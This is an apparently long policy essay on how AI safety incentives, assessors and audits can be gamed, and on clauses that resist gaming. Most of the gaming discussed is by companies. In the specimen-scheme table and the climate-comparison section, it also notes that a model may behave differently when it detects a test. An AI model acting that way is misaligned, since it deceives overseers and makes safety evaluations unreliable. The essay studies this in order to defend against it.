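The 50% figure doesn't show that prestige is hard to game, because the companies seeking it also keep the injury records. Nor does any of this prove that sites in the voluntary programme hide more injuries than other workplaces. Many of the sites may be unusually safe, and OSHA staff visit each site and interview its workers before admitting it, which should catch some of the worst offenders.

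Arbel's idea of honouring labs that solve recognised safety challenges would be harder to game. If a lab publishes its method, rivals can try to reproduce it, and they have the skill and motive to expose a false claim. An award for a good safety record would be much more like OSHA's flag, because outsiders cannot see most of what happens inside an AI company.

### Who checks AI companies now

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

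OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are a real improvement on the position of MORSECORP's consultant, who could report only to the client. An embedded assessor can also see training records, internal incident reports and other evidence that outside tests would not reveal. Companies could redact technical detail to protect a trade secret or prevent misuse, but the redactions could also hide the evidence a reader needs to judge the conclusion. A delay of a few weeks could matter if the government had to decide on a contract in the meantime.

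Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners work for a government regulator, though, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Banks pay for much of this supervision, but they pay the regulator, as in Gujarat's central fund. METR has access through an agreement with Anthropic. Even an honest assessor in that position may know that a harsh report could affect the next agreement.

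The audits Illinois requires will begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Each developer will hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system of compulsory audits.

Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would let labs pay their evaluators, provided the payment does not depend on the results. This would rule out bonuses for a pass, but it would not stop a lab from hiring a different evaluator the next year. If an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a lab and expects to keep the work for four more years, a critical report could put $8 million of future income at risk, even though this year's fee is guaranteed.

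Accounting firms and credit-rating agencies face the same pressure, and some resist it because their reputation is worth more to them than any single client. This protection is weaker in AI, where an evaluator may have only a handful of possible clients. But AI evaluators include non-profits whose donors value independence, and researchers who could easily find other work. Nobody has yet re-checked a random sample of AI evaluators' findings, so there are no figures for AI comparable to Gujarat's 7% and 59%.

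### Why a reward for catching violations can backfire

If assessors are too lenient because their clients pay them, the government could pay them instead. However, *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) found that paying assessors only when they catch a developer behaving unsafely can leave everyone worse protected, even though the rule appears efficient.

Their model has private assessors and competing AI developers. Each assessor decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. Assessors that invest often detect unsafe work, while the others never do. Developers know whether their assessor has invested before they decide how safely to work. Skipping safety precautions makes them faster, so in the cases that matter most, they take those precautions only if the assessor has invested.

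Under what Bova and colleagues call a bounty incentive, assessors earn money by reporting violations. When a careful assessor pays for its tools, developers see this and stop cutting corners, so the assessor has no violations to report and loses money. A careless assessor also earns no bounties, but it has spent nothing. Assessors therefore learn to be careless, and developers return to cutting corners.

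Under the paper's alternative, the vigilant incentive, the government pays every assessor in advance and takes the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. The table covers developers that adapt their behaviour to the assessor and uses the paper's main example, in which being careful costs 1 unit and the government pays 1.2.

| | Careful assessor's profit | Careless assessor's profit |
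|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each violation caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment lost if violations go undetected | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the second rule, care is profitable because the assessor earns its money by keeping developers safe, including in years when it finds nothing. In general, the payment *g* has to satisfy:

*g* > *c* ÷ (1 − *p*²)

Here *c* is the extra cost of being careful and *p* is the chance that a careless assessor catches an unsafe developer anyway. *p* is squared because the assessor watches two competing developers and, if both are unsafe, must catch both to keep its payment. If *p* is zero, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of care. If a careless assessor would catch half of all unsafe developers, the payment has to be at least a third higher, because a careless assessor is then less likely to lose it.

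Even in the model, the vigilant rule did not make every assessor careful. Where developers behaved unsafely no matter who assessed them, a careful assessor still missed some of them and lost its payment, so 1.2 units was too little to make care worthwhile. A much larger payment would make it worthwhile, but assessors would then also be strict where the risks were low and slow down harmless work. Bova and colleagues call this over-regulation and recommend generous payments only where an accident would do great harm to the public.

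The result comes from a simulation in which 50 assessors and 50 developers gradually copy their more successful peers. The market for advanced AI has far fewer of both. The bounty's failure also depends on whether developers can tell a careful assessor from a careless one. If they could not, some would misjudge their assessor, and careful assessors would collect some bounties. A lab that works with an assessor for months would probably have a fair idea of how careful the assessor is.

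The larger difficulty is that the government can take back a payment only if it finds out what the assessor missed. Bova and colleagues say that their scheme needs a government that can monitor the AI market itself. In Gujarat, the second team of inspectors checked the auditors' work, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accurate readings, whether a factory passed or failed. The Pentagon unit that gave LOGZONE its score of −170 could do similar checks, but the Cyber AB considers it infeasible to expand that unit to cover the whole industry. Re-checking a few dozen AI audits a year would need a much smaller staff, although they would have to be as skilled as the assessors they were checking.

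## Designing an AI safety incentive that is harder to game

A single AI safety incentive can combine fixes that governments have tried in other fields. The example below rewards developers of the most capable AI models. The government pays the reward in cash so that loss-making companies can claim it too.

| Clause | Terms | Gaming it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $5 million for each point above the benchmark, up to $50 million per developer; nothing for spending | Relabelling existing research |
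| Test | Secret prompts, renewed every quarter, half of them harmless requests that the model has to answer | Training on the test; refusing everything |
| Attempts | One per quarter, with every result published | Keeping the best of many tries |
| Version | A result counts only for the weights, filters and tools that customers use, according to sampled logs | Certifying one product and selling another |
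| Baseline | The best score of any comparable model before the scheme began, the same for every developer | Starting from a deliberately poor model |
| Assessor | A public agency picks the assessor at random and pays it from a central fund; a second team repeats some tests | Hiring a lenient assessor |
| Real-use checks | Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts, on random dates, with at least 1,000 requests each | Behaving well only under test |
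| Payment | Half when the assessor confirms the score, half two years later | Collecting the money before faults appear |
| Recovery | Repayment for any points that later checks do not confirm, plus a fine of up to $100 million for cheating or hiding a failure | Treating repayment as the only risk |
| Expiry | The scheme ends after three years unless an outside review finds that scores still track safety | Learning the test over time |

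Suppose the best comparable model scored 70 before the scheme began. The hypothetical firm from earlier, which also starts at 70, would still earn $50 million by reaching 80, and getting there would cost it $40 million through real work or $10 million through gaming. The benchmark stays at 70 for three years, so the firm's own progress does not count against it, unlike under the 1981 research credit.

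Even with all ten clauses, the government wastes its money if the firm would have reached 80 anyway. Using tests whose scores do not rise with general capability would reduce this waste, but no clause can establish what the firm would have scored without the incentive.

Paying for results has some theoretical support. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises a model in which developers race to build advanced AI and divide their resources between safety and performance. Subsidies restricted to safety research did some good, but subsidies for developers certified to reach a safety target, or penalties for those that missed it, could achieve significantly more at lower cost. This result assumes that the auditor can tell who will meet the target, which is the hard part in practice.

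The random dates and the minimum sample matter because a developer can exploit the lack of either. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports on its own system over 12 rounds while an auditor checks some of them. The auditor flags a report when:

|reported rate − true rate| > *ε* + 1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *n*)

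Here *m* is the reported rate, *n* is the number of cases it is based on and *ε* is any error the rules tolerate. Suppose *ε* is zero and a developer reports that its model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, but the true rate is 85%. With 1,000 cases, the auditor allows an error of 1.9 percentage points and catches the exaggeration, but with 100 cases, the auditor allows 5.9 points and the false report passes.

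When the simulated company knew the audit dates, it reported honestly on those dates and exaggerated on the others, so the auditor saw no gap. A rule to audit every round after the first suspicious one did not help, because no audited round looked suspicious. Keeping a random schedule private made the gap visible. Burnat and Davidson chose their settings to bring out each trick, so the results show which loopholes exist but not how often real companies use them.

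### How often the government has to catch gaming

Gaming earns the invented firm $40 million if nobody notices. If *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the fine in millions of dollars, gaming earns an average of 40 − *p*(50 + *F*), because a firm that gets caught returns the $50 million and pays the fine as well. Real work earns 10. Real work therefore pays better when:

*p* × (50 + *F*) > 30

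| Fine | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| $50 million | 30% |
| $100 million | 20% |
| $250 million | 10% |
| $550 million | 5% |

In this example, the firm saves $30 million by gaming the metric instead of doing the safety work. If better tools cut the cost of gaming from $10 million to $2 million, the saving rises to $38 million, and the chance of detection has to exceed 25% to deter gaming, even with the $100 million fine.

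Corporate fraud gives a rough idea of what *p* might be. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, new auditors, journalists and short sellers scrutinised its former clients. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares the alleged frauds revealed at these former clients with those revealed at other companies. It estimates that only about a third of frauds surface in normal times, with an error range of 24% to 45%.

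If the government caught a third of gaming firms, any fine above $40 million would be enough. If it caught 24%, the fine would have to exceed $75 million, which is still less than the specimen allows. But Dyck and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit, since even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. Accountants also have far more practice with company books than anyone has with AI safety tests.

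A fine can apply only if the developer broke a rule. Training a model on the style of a test may be legal, and without a fine the government would have to catch more than 60% of cases. The specimen requires repayment whenever later checks contradict the score, whatever the cause, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose recovering tax benefits from unsafe developers. If recovery required an accident, it would work reasonably well for frequent faults, such as leaks of personal data, but badly for rare ones. If gaming left a model with a 2% chance each year of causing a serious accident, the chance of one within two years would be about 4%. The fine would then have to exceed $700 million to make real safety work more profitable than gaming. Investigators might also fail to trace an attack to the model that helped plan it. For rare harms, nearly all of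 the chance of detecting gaming (*p*) therefore has to come from repeated tests, and even those may not include the request that would expose the fault.

### What strictness costs

Each safeguard that an honest firm has to pay for reduces its $10 million profit. Holding back $25 million for two years costs the firm about $4.3 million at 10% interest. If logs, records and legal advice cost another $6 million, the honest firm loses money, while a firm that games the metric undetected still earns almost $30 million. Paperwork therefore drives out honest firms first. A government does better to spend its own money on repeat tests, which mostly hurt firms that game.

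Heavy penalties can also deter honest firms if the tests are noisy. Suppose a repeat test wrongly fails an honest firm 5% of the time, and the firm then owes $150 million. It loses $7.5 million on average, three-quarters of its $10 million profit. At an error rate above 6.7%, it would not apply. If it had to repay only the $50 million reward, it could tolerate an error rate of up to 20%. This is a good reason to require proof of cheating or concealment before imposing the fine.

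The cost of proof is hardest on small developers. A start-up that could earn $2 million from the scheme would not spend $6 million on records. The government could accept simpler evidence for less capable models. It should not relax the requirements based on company size, because a large developer could then submit its model through a small subsidiary.

Strict scheduling also delays the credit. With one official attempt per quarter, a developer that fixes a fault the day after a test has to wait three months to receive it. The specimen pays nothing for valuable safety work that fits no category. Widening the definition would let companies relabel other work as safety work again, so separate grants would be a better way to fund the uncategorised work.

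### Graded rewards and contests

The specimen incentive pays for each point scored, so that a lucky result or a small exaggeration at the pass mark earns $5 million instead of the full $50 million. Gaming the metric is still more profitable than real safety work, as the hypothetical example showed.

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a minimum safety standard with a contest. Developers submit their models to a regulator, which bans any that fall below the standard. The regulator pairs the rest at random, and the safer model in each pair wins a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. The premium gives developers a reason to exceed the minimum. In the paper's experiments, compliance was 20% higher and participation 15% higher than under simpler rules.

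The model assumes that a higher score always costs more to reach and that the developer and the regulator test on the same kind of data, so it doesn't account for cheap gaming. If one developer in a pair could game its way to a higher score for a quarter of what honest improvement costs, it would win the premium, and its rival would have to game too or give up. There are also so few frontier developers that the same pairs would compete repeatedly and might quietly agree to aim only for the minimum score.

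### Paying for bad news

Rewarding good scores gives developers a reason to hide failures, so a government may want to reward disclosure too. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* shows that a well-designed self-reporting system saves enforcement effort because the authorities do not have to find the people who come forward.

Under a policy the Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 1995, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds the violation through regular self-audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that failures of reporting or record-keeping made up 91.5% of the violations companies reported, compared with 17.0% of those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. In one batch of 600 violations that the agency publicised, 511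 apparently concerned a telephone company that had not told local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, which partly explains the contrast. Still, the proposed fines also suggested that the self-reported violations were less serious. An AI developer could likewise fill a disclosure register with trivial faults and leave out the important ones.

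*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. A working-paper version found strong evidence of fewer toxic releases only at facilities that already had clean records, but regulators had reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities on average. A disclosure discount may therefore be worth more when it goes to developers with good records, and it should not reduce the number of unannounced tests.

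Paying a developer for each failure it reports would encourage it to create faults, as the cobra breeders created cobras. It is safer to let a developer that confesses to gaming keep part of its reward, but the repayment has to be the right size. Suppose a firm that hides its gaming expects to lose $45 million, given the penalties and the chance of detection. It will confess only if confessing costs less than that. But if confessing costs less than $30 million, the firm can game the test, confess and still earn more than it would from real work. The repayment should therefore fall between the two, at perhaps $40 million. The Environmental Protection Agency applies similar logic when it waives the punitive part of a fine but still charges companies for what they gained by breaking the rules.

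Some companies already pay outsiders to find failures. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for reports of safety and abuse risks, including those that involve no conventional security flaw. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the requirement that a failure be reproducible at least half the time, because this excludes rare failures that could do great damage. The essay counted only six rewarded reports, and the recent average payment was $250, the minimum. It favors the explanation that the company's systems are already fairly robust. But a company that pays for reports of its own failures also decides which reports qualify for payment.

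People who submit reports can also game a bounty. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 because worthless AI-written reports had overwhelmed it, according to LWN. They had asked people to declare whether they used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day.

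### Prizes and expiry dates

Prizes for published safety methods, like the honours Arbel proposes, are hard to game because rivals can check the methods. But Arbel points out that a lab pays to develop a breakthrough, and once it is published, competitors can use it for free. One of Arbel's remedies is a patent that the owner must license to everyone at a modest rate. License sales would also help show which methods work, because competitors are unlikely to pay for one that does not.

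Arbel's other model is Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its purchasing power to speed up COVID-19 vaccine development. As with orphan drugs, the comparison is weaker because AI safety has no equivalent of a clinical trial. Judges could plant a fault in a model and award a prize to whoever found it, but entrants might then build tools that find only planted faults. There seems to be no measured evidence yet on prizes for AI safety.

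Expiry dates limit how much developers learn about a test. In the model by Truong and colleagues, with 400 possible tasks and ten in each quarterly round, the upper limit on the harm from narrow preparation reaches 23% of its maximum after three years. It reaches 50% after ten years, the proposed life of the tax credit from Americans for Responsible Innovation. But a short scheme gives developers less reason to start research that takes five years to produce results. Those that profit from the scheme will also lobby for renewal, so the specimen leaves the review to outsiders.

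### What a model of safety subsidies leaves out

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the most favourable theoretical case for subsidies. In its model, one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses decide how much safety training to add before they compete for customers. They bear the cost of accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

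As long as the businesses do some safety training of their own, the total behind each chatbot is:

Safety training = (*βbA* ÷ *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

Here *λ* is what a business pays for a unit of training data, *b* is the cost of accidents when there is little training, *A* is how strongly a business's profit depends on its costs, and *β* is how quickly accidents fall as training data increases. If *β* is 1, a subsidy that cuts *λ* by 25% increases safety training by about 15% and reduces accident costs by about 13%.

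Subsidizing the businesses lets the provider cut back its own safety work, although total safety work still rises. If the provider already does so much that the businesses do none, only a subsidy to the provider makes the product safer. Without help, the provider may invest too little because its negotiated fees do not fully compensate it for the benefits to the businesses. In the economic model, minimum standards and fines also increase safety and need no public subsidy. But they reduce profits, and a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market.

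Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with an audit that works and fines large enough to make companies comply, so every subsidised dollar buys real safety training rather than relabelled spending. The model also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only errors that shrink predictably with more data. It can help a government decide whom to subsidise, but only after the government has found a way to prevent gaming.

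### Would mandates or liability be harder to game?

A mandate often relies on the same tests as an incentive, and companies can cheat on them in the same ways. Volkswagen and the factories in Gujarat were evading legal limits. Failing a mandatory test can shut a company out of its whole market, which makes cheating more tempting than a $50 million reward does.

A mandate covers every company, so they cannot opt in only when the terms suit them. The government pays nothing, so companies gain nothing by relabelling research as safety work, and because the standard is fixed, they have no baseline to inflate. A mandate is a better choice than an incentive for safeguards that are cheap and easy for an inspector to see.

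Liability depends on actual harm, so a company cannot avoid it by scoring well on a test. The company can still hide evidence or dispute the cause, and it cannot pay more than it owns. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball's example of a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage with the help of a model from Anthropic, which Ball values at $800 billion. The company's entire value would cover only 16% of the damage. Liability is therefore hard to game for common, traceable harms but offers weak protection against catastrophes.

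An incentive has one advantage over penalties imposed by a regulator or court. The government holds the money until the developer has proved that it qualifies, so it doesn't have to find a violation and then collect.

### Where the climate comparison breaks down

Climate schemes can convert every greenhouse gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide, but AI risk has no common unit. Nobody knows how many privacy leaks equal one answer that helps somebody make a weapon, so any overall score depends on weights that someone has to choose. Developers will look for the points that cost least to earn, which may have little to do with the worst dangers. The specimen has this weakness too, since it pays $5 million for a point whatever danger it concerns.

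Averages are also more useful for emissions than for AI safety, because clean power can offset dirty power, but safe answers do not offset a dangerous one. Measurements of AI safety go out of date much faster, since developers change their models every few months while a wind farm stays much the same for 20 years. They are also less reliable to begin with, because a model may respond to signs that it is being tested.

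The small number of companies makes frequent testing easier for the government. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits from September 2026. Six companies signed it: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The Pentagon, by comparison, had more than 100,000 contractors to check. A government could repeat the tests on all six companies every quarter. If each repeat cost $1 million per company, the total would be $24 million a year, less than half of one firm's reward. That might raise the chance of detection well above the levels common in corporate fraud. Quarterly testing would not help with a buyers' credit that covered thousands of products built on those companies' models.

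### Is there really little downside?

Arbel argues that safety incentives have little downside because they "foreclose nothing" and can even prepare the way for law. Volvo made three-point seat belts standard in 1959, nine years before the US government required belts in new cars. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up its own body to spread safety norms, which regulators later codified. Arbel hopes that practices encouraged by incentives will likewise become the standard of "reasonable care" that courts apply in negligence cases.

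The same route could spread bad practices. If developers gamed the incentive, a court might treat what they did as reasonable care, and a weak safeguard would then shield them from liability to the people it failed to protect. Customers might also rely on a certified product for work they would otherwise have checked. Seat belts are a poor guide here because they are easier to test than AI safeguards. Anyone can crash a car with a dummy in it and see whether the belt holds.

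A gamed incentive could also replace a stronger rule. Gan models three labs racing through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing brings a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety reduces this to 53.6%, while a common cap on the share that labs use to make AI more capable reduces it to 4.1%. These figures follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. But if they are even roughly right about which rule reduces risk more, a reward for safety work that persuaded lawmakers to drop such a cap would do harm even if nobody gamed it.

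No government has yet tested whether an AI safety reward would have that effect. American states passed binding AI laws while the tax proposals were under discussion. This is mildly reassuring, but Congress has not enacted a credit that could have displaced those laws. Arbel's claim is most plausible for a reward that gives winners only money. A law could state that the reward is no defence in court and does not exempt a developer from inspections.
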